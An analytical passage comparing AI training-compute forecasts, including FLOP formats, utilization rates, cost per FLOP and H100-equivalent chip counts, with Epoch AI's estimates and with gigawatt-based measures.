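Dean is the most explicit about format, stating that FLOP means FP16 operations. He puts the largest training run expected by early 2027 at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 4 × 10^28 in FP8, which assumes that FP8 doubles training speed. With the 22% gain NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200, the FP8 figure would be 2.4 × 10^28.

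Dean's utilization figures are less consistent. He uses 40% in the projection of the leading company's compute and 30% in its yearly budgets, while a note gives 35% for pretraining and 20% for later training. He expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the twofold difference between 20% and 40% equals about seven months of growth. That would hardly matter in a forecast for the 2050s, but in AI 2027, AI goes from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher in about six months.

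Dean's costs fit the current evidence fairly well. For 2026 he projects 4 × 10^28 FLOP for $30 billion, or 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, slightly below the estimate for an owned GB200. Another of his tables gives a 2026 cost of $40 billion, or 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. He also expects FLOP per dollar to improve 1.2-fold in 2027, yet his spending and chip counts imply that the hourly cost of an H100-equivalent rises from $0.86 in 2026 to $1.30 in early 2027.

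Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, with the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s by that measure, but as 3.8 by the TPP that Epoch AI uses in its price trend, because its FP4 is fast. Dean's definition also uses TPP, so his forecasts aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's counts once many GB300s are in use.

Forecasts also need to distinguish chips that companies have bought from chips that are running. Dean predicted that 18 million H100-equivalents would be available by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million by then and that 16 million were operating, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation. Dean's forecast was 10% too low for chips sold, or about 13% too high for chips operating. Either error is impressively small, and the difference in units could easily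 account for it.

Measuring compute in gigawatts avoids having to choose a number format but leaves out improvements in efficiency. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.5-fold, from 386,000 to 1.7 million, because the newer chips do more computation per watt. Comparisons between countries can change even more. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, since Chinese chips use more power for the same work. It uses gigawatts because its readers plan electricity grids and because the US and Europe use the same chips.

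The number of operations a developer performs depends on utilization as well as on its count of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Running for a year at 20% to 40% of 16-bit peak, that much hardware would perform 1.1 to 2.2 × 10^28 operations. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, as it has in recent training runs, this twofold range moves a forecast date by about five months.
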